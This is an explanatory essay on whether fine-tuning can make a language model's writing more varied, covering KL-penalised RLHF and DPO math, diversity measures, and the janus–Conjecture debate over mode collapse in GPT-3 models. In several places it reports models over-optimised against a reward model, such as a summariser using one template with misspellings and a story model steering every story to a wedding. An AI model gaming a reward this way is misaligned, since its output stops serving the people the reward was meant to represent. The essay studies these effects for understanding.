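# Whether fine-tuning can make a language model's writing more varied

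## The claim, and what "more varied" can mean

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Companies that make chatbots first train a base model only to predict text, then train it further to answer requests helpfully. This further training, called fine-tuning, usually makes the model's writing less varied. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), one model's score for variety of meaning was 0.46 after training on examples and 0.21 after reinforcement learning on preferences. One argument that fine-tuning need not reduce variety is that it moves a model towards whatever its graders like, and people who read a lot of machine-written prose might well like something that stands out.

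The argument is easy to state loosely and hard to test, mostly because "varied" covers several different things.

### From base model to assistant

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts using the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained a base model on roughly 120,000 posts with accompanying summaries to make those summaries more probable. They then used about 64,000 existing human comparisons between pairs of summaries to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. A reward model takes one prompt and one answer and returns one number. In the last stage, the summariser wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them,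 and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted probability towards the ones that scored well.

The quantity that this last stage tries to maximise is

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL

where x is the prompt, y the answer and RM the reward model's score. The term on the right is the KL penalty. It grows as the tuned model's probabilities drift away from those of the model that entered the stage, and β sets its price (Kirk and colleagues used 0.05). Without it, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer, as Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, point out. So in theory the penalty protects variety. In practice it protects less than one might hope. It ties the tuned model to the supervised model, not to the base model, so it does nothing to restore variety that supervised fine-tuning has already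 removed. And when Kirk and colleagues raised β, the summaries got worse and the variety among summaries of the same post went down as well.

Supervised fine-tuning does not inherently make a model's writing more uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on people's survey answers and on human solutions to programming exercises. On the programming data, some models started out more repetitive than people and others less, and training moved both groups towards the human level. So given enough examples, a model that learns by imitation ends up about as varied as the examples. If a few writers produced all the examples under one style guide, the model's writing will be narrow because the examples are.

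Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The model learns the difference between the two answers and can exaggerate it well beyond either one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a model trained on pairs in which the preferred answer had more sections than the rejected one. The model ended up turning nearly every word into a section heading. Training it to imitate the preferred answers would have added sections only where those answers had more than the model already wrote. DPO can amplify a difference in any direction, so a mild preference for either unusual or ordinary answers could change a model's writing a great deal.

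### The argument at its strongest

A base model's most likely phrases are stock phrases, because its training text makes those most likely. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, report that Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that human judges do not reliably rate high-probability text highly. Someone who reads a single stock answer may find nothing wrong with it, but a paid grader who reads hundreds will tire of the same rhythm and closing flourish. Between two equally competent answers, this grader picks the one in the less overused style. Tuning then moves probability from the overused style, which had most of it, to styles that had little. This flattens the distribution and makes the model's writing more varied.

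The premise about tired readers is plausible. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, complains that even good chatbot prose leaves the reader dazed: "There is no relief from the chipper clever tone". It also seems right that preference tuning can change style, and that people care a good deal about style. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defends work on style against the charge that it is superficial, calling style "a never-ending source of human value".

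No single text seems to have introduced this argument. It fits best as a reply in a debate that ran on internet forums from late 2022, after the pseudonymous writer janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's answers on a few near-identical ones. Janus had repeatedly asked one of OpenAI's tuned models whether bugs are real and got almost the same evasive paragraph each time, with the model often assigning more than 99% probability to the next word. Janus blamed RLHF, but added a correction when it emerged that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on that model. The AI company Conjecture disputed the link between RLHF and collapse in a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023). Its reason was that the KL penalty keeps a model's entropy near where it started, which is unrelated to graders getting bored.

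The step from the grader to the reward model looks shaky even before any measurement. A grader's boredom depends on what they have read earlier that day, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately. The model therefore learns a fixed preference against whatever the graders were tired of when they labelled the answers. If tuning then settles on a new style that human readers would also tire of, the reward model keeps scoring it highly until somebody collects new ratings.

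The reward model may also fail to learn the grader's taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of creative texts matched for objective quality, so that only subjective preference separated them. Reward models of the type most common in RLHF picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, when chance would be 50%. Another architecture did about 30 percentage points better, so these preferences can be learned. But a grader's excellent and adventurous taste does not help much if the reward model's scores are close to noise.

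The last step, from "less common styles gain probability" to "the writing becomes more varied", is also shaky, because whether it follows depends on what the graders reward.

### Three things a grader could be rewarding

Suppose a grader gives extra marks for an unexpected voice, and a ghost story narrated by the boiler in the basement gets the top score. The best strategy is then to have the boiler narrate every ghost story, and the tuned model learns to do so. Variety grows for a while, as boiler stories rise from one in a thousand to, say, one in three, and a strong enough KL penalty could stop the rise there. But the bonus rewards difference from the base model's habits, so the model can earn it by repeating a single new one.

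A grader who sees only one answer cannot judge variety. If one knock-knock joke is slightly better than every other the model can produce, the model gets the best ratings by giving that joke to every user who asks for one, and no individual rater will notice the repetition. Gwern argues similarly in *Generative AI mode collapse* that the problem persists because tuning makes the default answer look better immediately, while the loss of variety shows only across a large body of output.

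An obvious remedy is to grade several answers together. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes instructions for a judge that reads four responses and gives them a single score for stylistic diversity, from 1 to 10. The lowest scores go to batches whose responses read like small edits of each other. Under a set-level reward like this, a second copy of an excellent answer adds nothing. For example, if a boiler narrated one story in the batch, the other three would need different narrators.

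The variety might instead come from differences among the graders, some of whom like terse prose and some ornate. Ordinary preference tuning discards most of this variety. Skobelev and colleagues cite work showing that pooling graders with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Suppose that, of 100 graders, 40 rank terse over plain over ornate, 40 rank ornate over plain over terse, and 20 like plain best and split evenly on the other two. Plain gets 120 points, while terse and ornate get 90 each. Plain therefore gets the highest reward, and a model trained on this reward will drift towards plain prose even though 80 of the graders prefer another style. For disagreement among graders to produce varied output, the training has to keep track of which graders preferred which style.

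### One joke five times, or five jokes

Researchers have several ways to put a number on variety, and the numbers can point in opposite directions. Here are two sets of five answers to the request "Tell me a joke". The answers in one set are all the same joke:

- What do you call a fake noodle? An impasta.
- Counterfeit spaghetti has a name: impasta.
- My noodles were forgeries, pure impasta.
- Police arrested some phony linguine yesterday, a suspected impasta.
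- Beware of pretend macaroni; it's an impasta.

The other set has five different jokes on one formula:

- What do you call a fake noodle? An impasta.
- What do you call a sleeping bull? A bulldozer.
- What do you call a fish with no eyes? Fsh.
- What do you call a bear with no teeth? A gummy bear.
- What do you call cheese that isn't yours? Nacho cheese.

Suppose that one model gives each answer in the noodle set a probability of one fifth, and another model does the same with the five jokes. For the measures of meaning, suppose also that any two wordings of the noodle joke have a similarity of 0.9 and any two different jokes a similarity of 0.2. (These two values are made up for illustration; everything else in the table follows from them or from the texts.)

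| Measure | One joke, five wordings | Five jokes, one formula |
|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Entropy of the first word | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Distinct word pairs as a share of all word pairs | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Vendi score | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Output entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its possible answers. Five equally likely answers give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, regardless of their content, so the two sets of jokes tie. Token entropy applies the same formula to the next token, the word or part of a word that the model is about to write, and is more misleading here. The noodle jokes differ from the first word on, so all of their entropy is at that word. The five different jokes all start with "What do you call", so someone who looked only at the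 opening words would conclude that the model that wrote them had collapsed.

One measure of lexical diversity is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) divided by the total number of n-grams. The five wordings of one joke score clearly higher on this measure. Some of the gap is due to length, because longer texts repeat more words, and Kirk and colleagues use a version that corrects for this.

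Embedding distance is the usual measure of semantic diversity. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings near each other, and the score is the average distance between pairs. This score ranks the jokes correctly, at least when the similarities are as reliable as those assumed here, but they aren't always. In the discussion under *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, its author reports trying an embedding model on the completions and giving up because it put similar ones far apart.

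The Vendi score converts the similarities between answers into an effective number of different answers. For n answers, the score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, with ones on the diagonal, after every entry is divided by n. Five answers score 1 if they are identical and 5 if they have nothing in common. Skobelev and colleagues use a simpler related measure, one divided by the expected similarity of two independent draws, which gives 1.1 for the noodle set and 2.8 for the five jokes.

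Real models, too, can vary their wording while repeating the same meaning. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, told janus about a model that his colleagues had trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Every story it continued ended up at a wedding party. A commenter in the same discussion under the Conjecture post observed that such a model's token entropy might look normal, since a story can reach a wedding in many different ways.

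### Noise is varied too

A model that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has an entropy of 15.6 bits per token, the maximum for a vocabulary of that size. Its output is also useless, so we can learn little from higher entropy alone. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities when a model writes, moves its output partway toward this randomness. When Janus tried this on the answers about bugs, little changed at a temperature of 1.4, the text quickly became incoherent at 1.9, and no setting in between restored a range of sensible answers. Sumita and colleagues found that the quality of translations and summaries held roughly steady up to a temperature of 1.0 and dropped sharply beyond it.

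Many comparisons start from the base model. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the base version of Llama-3-8B produced 3.15 times as many distinct meanings as the tuned version, but the tuned version scored 5.95 times higher on quality. Some of the base model's extra meanings may therefore not be ones a reader would want.

Shypula and colleagues propose measuring "effective semantic diversity", the number of valid answers with different meanings divided by the number of all answers. For programs, they could check both parts mechanically: a program is valid if it runs without errors on every test input, and two programs mean the same if they return the same outputs. Preference-tuned models scored higher on this measure than base models and supervised ones because many more of their programs were valid, even though those valid programs were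 less varied.

That result is useful to anyone who needs many usable programs, but it doesn't support the argument about graders, because a grader who cared only about whether the code works would produce the same rise. To show that a preference for unusual answers increases variety, one has to compare answers of equal quality.

### Within one prompt and across many

The jokes were all answers to one request. Variety across requests is a different quantity, and the two are related by an identity from information theory:

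H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y)

X is the prompt and Y is the model's answer. H(Y) is the entropy of the model's answers across all prompts. H(Y|X) is the entropy of its answers to a single prompt, averaged over prompts. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the answer.

Suppose users send eight kinds of request equally often, each asking for a different style, such as a limerick, a legal notice or a sea shanty. A base model that ignores the request and picks uniformly at random from four common styles has H(Y|X) = 2 bits and I(X;Y) = 0, so H(Y) = 2 bits. A tuned model that always writes in the requested style has H(Y|X) = 0 and I(X;Y) = 3 bits, so H(Y) = 3 bits. The tuned model gives near-identical answers to any one request, but it writes in twice as many styles overall. Again, graders don't need to value novelty to produce this result, because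 rewarding the model for following instructions is enough.

Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts to measure variety within a prompt, and took one summary per post to measure variety across prompts. Within a prompt, the RLHF model's summaries were far less varied in words and meaning than those of the supervised fine-tuned model, but across prompts they were only slightly less varied. They also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, with no reinforcement learning. Across prompts, the chosen summaries were about as varied as the supervised model's, or more so. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain the loss across prompts. Sumita and colleagues report that Guo and colleagues found instruction-tuned models more varied across prompts than their base models in wording but less varied in meaning.

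The summarisation results don't show how many styles a tuned model can produce on request, because none of the Reddit posts included a request for a particular style. Chatbots have sometimes done this badly. Gwern's examples in *Generative AI mode collapse* include models that refuse to write unrhymed verse, and that steer a poem towards rhyme when the user has started it without rhyme.

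## When a grader's taste raises or lowers entropy

We can partly calculate whether a taste for unusual answers makes a model's output more varied. For a single prompt, the starting model's probabilities, the reward for each answer and the size of the KL penalty determine the distribution that preference tuning aims at. We can then compare that distribution's entropy with the starting model's. This measures only output entropy, not variety of wording or meaning.

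### The distribution that tuning aims at

Write π_ref(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, π(y) for the probability under the model being tuned, and r(y) for the reward. The KL penalty is β times the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the answers the tuned model writes. Preference tuning therefore tries to maximise the average, over those answers, of

r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − β log π(y)

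Now take each starting probability, multiply it by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by whatever constant Z makes the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) + β log π_ref(y) = β log π*(y) + β log Z. Substituting this into the quantity to maximise gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z doesn't depend on the tuned model, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible tuned model is π*.

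Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. DPO, introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, has the same optimum. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the formula gives the direction in which the model changes.

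The smaller β is, the more strongly the reward affects the tuned model. If one answer scores a point higher than another, tuning multiplies its probability relative to the other by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 7.4 when β is 0.5.

### What has to be true for entropy to rise

Let t = 1/β stand for that pressure. At t = 0 the model is unchanged. Raising t slightly changes each answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the current average. Working this through the definition of entropy gives

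dH/dt = −Cov(r, log π_ref) − t · Var(r)

where the covariance and variance are over the answers that the model currently writes. At the very start t is zero and only the covariance counts. It is positive when well-rewarded answers tend to be the likely ones. So entropy begins to rise only if graders, on average, prefer answers that the starting model finds unlikely.

The variance term lowers entropy except when it is zero, which happens only at the start of training or when all the answers the model still writes score the same. So even a reward unrelated to typicality will tend to narrow the output once the optimization pressure is more than slight.

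Researchers who train models to solve maths problems have studied the same relation one training step at a time. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) explains it with single tokens. Rewarding a token that was already likely sharpens the distribution, and rewarding an unlikely one flattens it. Penalties have the opposite effect. If the starting model tends to give the right answers high probability, the covariance is positive and entropy falls, even under the simplest training algorithms.

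This seems to be the usual case in practice, at least in mathematics. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training and matched the measured changes in entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and those changes. It suggests this is because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one people train with. The covariance probably predicts the direction of a change in entropy better than its size. Neither study measured variety in prose.

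For writing, the condition is more demanding than it looks, because the answers a model finds unlikely are a mixed bag. Some are good and unusual. Many more are ungrammatical, off topic or gibberish, and graders rightly mark those down. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Kind of answer | How many | Starting probability of each | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fresh | 10 | 0.03 | +1 |
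| Nonsense | 200 | 0.001 | −1 |

Although these graders prefer fresh answers to the stock one, the covariance is positive and entropy falls from the start, dropping from 4.01 bits to 3.56 at β = 1. Entropy would begin to rise only if the graders gave a full point for freshness and deducted no more than about a quarter of a point for nonsense.

Among the sensible answers alone, however, entropy rose from 2.20 bits before tuning to 3.02 bits after (with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1). The graders' taste had the effect the argument predicts on these answers, but the loss of nonsense lowered total entropy and hid the increase. A fall in total output entropy after tuning is therefore weak evidence against the argument.

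### A taste for the typical, and a taste against it

To separate taste from quality, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, split the reward into two parts, plus a noise term that plays no role here:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The first part is how good the answer actually is. The second uses the base model's log-probability as a stand-in for how typical the text is. A positive typicality weight α means graders give extra credit to familiar text. Zhang and colleagues expect this from psychology, since people tend to like what they have met before and can process easily. They estimate α at about 0.6 in one set of ratings. The argument about bored graders holds only if α is negative.

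Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The second factor is the same for all equally good answers, so tuning only raises their starting probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. This makes the likely answers even more likely if γ is above 1, and brings the probabilities closer together if γ is between 0 and 1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that a KL penalty is the sum of a bonus for entropy and a term that favours answers likely under the starting model. Both have weight β. The penalty therefore already contains a preference for typical text, which the graders' α adds to or subtracts from. The exponent γ is the total preference for typical text divided by the weight on entropy, (β + α)/β.

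Suppose a model can answer a request in four equally good styles, with starting probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. These probabilities are again invented, and the rest of the table follows from them by arithmetic.

| α | β | γ | Commonest style | Second | Third | Rarest style | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.32 bits |
| +0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.80 bits |
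| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.81 bits |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 bits |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 1.61 bits |
| −0.5 | 0.125 | −3 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.69 bits |

With a taste for the typical, the commonest style takes 85% of the output. With an equally strong taste for the unusual, entropy rises at first, and at β = 0.5 the four styles are level. If β falls further, γ turns negative and the order of the styles reverses. By β = 0.125 the model writes in what used to be its rarest style 86% of the time, and its output is much less varied than before tuning. (Entropy drops below its starting value once β is a little under 0.2.)

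The graders' taste is the same in the last four rows, and only the pressure changes. With enough pressure, the model makes the boiler the narrator of every ghost story.

The formula's restriction to meaningful answers matters more when α is negative than when it is positive. Zhang and colleagues make this restriction because a well-trained model is unlikely to produce other answers. It is safe when γ is above 1, because a high exponent suppresses unlikely text anyway, but not near γ = 0, where the starting probabilities stop counting and gibberish vastly outnumbers good answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. At γ = 0 and β = 0.5, random strings would have to score about 54 points below a good answer for all of them together to be no more probable than that one answer. No real grader's liking for the unusual extends to random strings, so a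 negative α can only describe a taste within some range of competent writing.

The other assumption is that tuning starts from the base model. When it starts from a supervised model, typicality is still measured by the base model's probabilities, so tuning multiplies the starting probabilities of equally good answers by π_base(y)^(α/β). If supervised fine-tuning has already made one of the base model's common styles rare, graders who dislike that style will make it rarer still and narrow the output.

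### What happens when the penalty is weak

Without a KL penalty, putting all the probability on the top-scoring answer maximizes the expected reward. This is because the expected reward, the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all answers, is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from an answer that scores 8 to one that scores 9 adds 0.01 to the expected reward, regardless of how much probability either already has. If several answers tie for best, any mixture of them gives the same expected reward as one of them alone.

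This holds for any reward that depends only on the answer, including one that heavily favours originality. Korbak and colleagues stress that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text, the optimum would still be a model that repeats its best answer. The KL penalty avoids this because it works like a reward that values an answer less as the model comes to write it more often.

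How much protection it gives is disputed, or at least people describe it very differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since any answer that was possible before tuning keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but a probability can be above zero and still be so small that no user will ever see the answer. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, look at ratios between answers instead. For any two answers, the formula for π* gives

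log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

A difference in reward therefore becomes an exponential difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues call a β of 0.001 common. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, it ends up more than 10^43 times as likely. At the 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used for summaries, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by only 7.4, but a gap of a full point multiplies it by nearly 500 million. (A given β means little without the scale of the rewards, so the two settings aren't directly comparable.)

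This is why small errors in a reward model can have large effects. Suppose two stories are equally good and equally unusual, but the reward model scores one 0.1 higher for no reason. If the penalty is weak, the other story almost disappears from the fine-tuned model's output, even though the graders may have had no preference between the two.

In the opposite case, where good answers score exactly the same, the reward difference in the formula is zero, so the ratio between two answers' probabilities stays where the starting model had it. If one was 15 times as likely as the other, it still is. Changing β doesn't alter this, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the KL divergence doesn't either. A bored grader who rates a fresh style just as highly as the stock one therefore leaves the stock one as dominant as it was. To make the fresh style more common relative to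 the stock one, the grader has to rate it higher.

GX-Chen and colleagues also show that two answers end up equally likely when the rarer one's extra reward equals β times the difference between their starting log-probabilities. In one of their simulations, the answer that started out likelier had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one had a reward of 1.0. The formula predicted that the rarer answer would become the likelier one once β fell below about 0.13, and it did as they lowered β from 0.15 to 0.10. The four styles above all meet this condition at β = 0.5, so they end up equally likely there. The researchers also base a corrected reward, called MARA, on this condition.

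Training can produce less variety than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to print either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β settings, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model always printing the same number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The runs that settled on 2 can't have reached the theoretical optimum, because the optimum keeps the starting model's preference between two equally rewarded answers.

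Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism that would explain this. In their idealised model of training without a penalty, each answer gets a push equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Of two equally good answers, the one the model already writes more often gets the larger push, which widens its lead and makes its next push larger still. A run in which 2 happened to come up more often early on could therefore settle on 2.

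The feedback changes the model only when some answers earn less reward than others, because equal rewards make every advantage zero. The drift slows as the worse answers disappear. Sinha and colleagues also tested a grid world with several equally rewarded peaks, where ordinary training put most of the probability on one peak even though it included an entropy bonus.

### How entropy can rise

Mild pressure can make the output more varied and keep it that way if graders prefer the less usual of two equally good answers and β is large compared with the strength of that preference. But β also controls how much tuning improves quality. An answer that scores three points below another keeps about 5% of its relative probability at β = 1, but only 0.0006% at β = 0.25. A developer who wants to get rid of bad answers will prefer the lower setting, which in the example of the four styles is already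 past the point of greatest variety. Mild pressure works best when the reward scores good answers far above bad ones and only slightly favors some good answers over others.

An entropy bonus can also raise entropy, by directly rewarding the model for spreading probability out. If the bonus has weight τ, the exponent on the starting probabilities becomes (β + α)/(β + τ). If graders are indifferent to typicality and τ and β are both 1, the exponent is 0.5 and the four styles reach 1.81 bits, the same as with bored graders at β = 1. As long as α isn't negative, a larger bonus brings the styles closer to equal probability but never makes the rarer ones more likely than the common ones. However, the bonus also weakens the effect of quality and rewards nonsense as much as a fresh style. Differences in reward still have an exponential effect on the probabilities.

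Graders could in principle supply something much like this bonus. If they rated the current model's answers after every small update, and marked down whatever it now wrote too often, their preference would follow its habits instead of the starting model's. A reward of −log π(y), averaged over the model's output, is exactly its entropy. Such graders would keep the model's styles in balance, whereas a frozen reward model pushes it towards a new favourite style. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses the reverse arrangement, in which a model earns reward for answers it already considers highly probable, and finds that each update lowers entropy.

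Developers can also change the training algorithm so that entropy falls less. Cui and colleagues restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, they report that one version of this method kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level where it settled under ordinary training. Average scores on seven maths benchmarks also rose, by 2.0 points for a smaller model and 6.4 for a larger one.

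Many algorithms cap how far a token's probability can move in one update. Petrenko and colleagues found that a cap that leaves more room for increases than for decreases keeps entropy steady, and that a common way of rounding numbers to 16 bits has the opposite effect. Details like these can change a model's entropy even when graders' taste stays the same, which makes it harder to infer that taste from a finished model.

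A set-level reward changes the objective. Suppose training draws two answers independently and gives a reward of 1 if they differ in style and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the styles. For the four styles, that is 0.475 before tuning, 0.75 if all four are equally likely, and 0 if the model always uses the same one. The expected reward isn't linear in the probabilities, so collapse to one style is now the worst outcome.

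Sinha and colleagues get a similar effect by dividing each answer's reward by the fraction of its group that gives the same answer. If six of eight answers tell joke A and two tell joke B, and both jokes score one point, each copy of A gets a reward of 1.33 and each copy of B gets 4. Training moves probability towards B until the two are equally common. In their analysis, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward, so a joke that scores half as much as another would still appear half as often.

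Rewarding variety requires a way to tell which answers count as the same. Sinha and colleagues could check this exactly in their grid world by seeing whether two runs ended on the same square. With stories or jokes, it takes a judgement about meaning or style. If the training code compared the text word for word, the five wordings of the noodle joke would count as five different answers, and the model could get the full reward for variety without learning another joke.

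## OpenAI's GPT-3 models: an early report of higher entropy after tuning

In March 2023, Conjecture's reply to janus claimed that a model trained with RLHF sometimes had higher output entropy than its base model. If so, training on ordinary graders' ratings might make a model's answers more varied, even if nobody asks the graders to reward originality. But the claim was based on a few prompts, most of which asked for a random number, and its author soon had to weaken it.

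The dispute involved four OpenAI models. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from the base model code-davinci-002. The fourth model, an older base model called davinci, was included partly by mistake.

### The number 97

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus, who also worked at Conjecture at the time, asked davinci and the tuned model text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a little extra on 42. The tuned model's top answer was 97. Across differently worded prompts, its top answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to about 70%.

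An even spread over the 101 possible integers has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If one number gets 10% of the probability, the entropy can still be as high as 6.45 bits, but if one number gets 70%, it can't exceed 2.87 bits. So the loss of entropy ranged from possibly slight to severe, depending on how janus phrased the request.

People are bad at picking random numbers, so the tuned model might just have been imitating a person. To rule this out, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. On these prompts, the tuned model favoured the highest number. When the prompt looked like a Python session, its answers were spread fairly evenly, and more evenly than davinci's. Putting the same code inside a chat mostly undid the improvement.

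Graders' preferences are unlikely to explain this, since nobody has a reason to rate 97 above 96. Janus found that the tuned model's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to the base model's, except that 42 was often at the top of both. A general preference for typical text doesn't explain that either, because it would exaggerate the base model's ranking, while a strong enough preference for unusual text would reverse it.

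According to the later correction, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model answers that human labellers had scored 7 out of 7. Human ratings had therefore shaped the model only by selecting examples for it to imitate. Most of the selected answers came from models that OpenAI had already tuned. If RLHF had made some of those models less varied, text-davinci-002 could have become less varied by imitating them, and outsiders had no way to check.

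Janus still thought that RLHF could cause collapse, and pointed to models that OpenAI had trained too hard against a reward model. One of them summarized nearly every Reddit post using the same template, with misspellings such as "postponees".

### Conjecture's test

OpenAI did use RLHF on text-davinci-003, which came out after janus's post. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 and a base model on five random-number prompts. Two were janus's own, the plain request for a random integer and a conversation in which a user asks a friendly AI assistant to think of one. A third asked for a number "uniformly at random between 1 and 100". The last two imitated a Python session and a command-line session, each with a program about to print a random number.

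For each prompt, the author computed the entropy of the next token, and that token was normally the entire number. OpenAI's interface didn't return a probability for every token, so the graphs have error bars to show how high the entropy could be.

The collapse onto 97 appeared in text-davinci-002 but not in the RLHF model. Across janus's two prompts and the two computer sessions, the base model's entropy wasn't consistently higher than the tuned models'. On the "uniformly at random" prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three.

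The post originally used davinci as its base model. After commenters pointed out that code-davinci-002 was the right comparison, the author added it as the main baseline. The author said this changed little, except that the new baseline never had "starkly the lowest entropy", as davinci had in one case. But that case was the most surprising result in the post. In the edited version, the author also concedes that the "uniformly at random" result is weaker than hoped, because text-davinci-002 didn't seem to answer that prompt with a number from 0 to 100. The RLHF model's entropy was still higher than the base model's on that prompt, but this comparison covers only one prompt and one token.

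The author also tried one of janus's stories, a greentext (a story told in short lines, in the style of the forum 4chan) about a lawyer hired to represent a Google chatbot. In text-davinci-002's versions, the narrator kept walking out soon after the story began. The author got similar results from davinci, with the narrator leaving in six of ten continuations and three others getting stuck repeating themselves.

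However, the author sampled these at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive. At that setting, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about ten times as likely. The test shows that walking out was a likely continuation for a base model too, which is a fair point against janus. It doesn't show how often davinci would have produced it at the usual temperature of 1.

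The theoretical argument was that the KL penalty limits how far entropy can fall. A footnote gives a bound, with the caveat that its constants may be too large for the bound to matter in practice. An example suggests the caveat is justified. Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities on all 101 numbers, and the reward model scores 97 a quarter of a point above the rest. With β at 0.05, the optimal tuned model gives 97 about 60% of the probability, close to the worst that janus saw.

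After writing the post, the author added a note accepting OpenAI's later technical report on GPT-4 as an example of RLHF lowering entropy. The author also accepted that over-trained models have low entropy. In the end, the author claimed only that the pattern was less clear-cut than forum users believed, and knew of no strong argument why RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

### What next-token entropy misses

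One commenter objected that the graphs measured the wrong thing. A strong chess player facing a weak one may have many equally good moves, all of which end in the same victory. In the same way, a model can have many choices at every word and still write only one kind of story.

The commenter's example was the over-trained model that Christiano had described to janus. The model's stories all ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot got there plausibly, but at least once the model ended its story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

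This could easily go unnoticed on a graph of token entropy. Suppose a story is 400 tokens long and averages 2 bits of entropy per token, or 800 bits in total. Choosing evenly among 16 kinds of ending accounts for only 4 of those bits. If every story now ends in a wedding and nothing else changes, the average falls from 2.00 bits per token to 1.99.

This objection doesn't affect the random-number results, where the answer is a single token, so its entropy captures all the variety. But it does mean we can learn almost nothing about stories or poems from those results. The commenter suggested measuring entropy over longer stretches of text, or comparing whole samples with embeddings, which the author had tried without success.

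The commenter's experience with poetry also suggested less variety after tuning. When asked for Japanese waka verse, text-davinci-003 produced only unusable greeting-card sentiment, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and even switched forms. The commenter ranked davinci as the most varied model, followed by text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003. This is one reader's impression, and it mixes quality with variety, but it is at least about writing.

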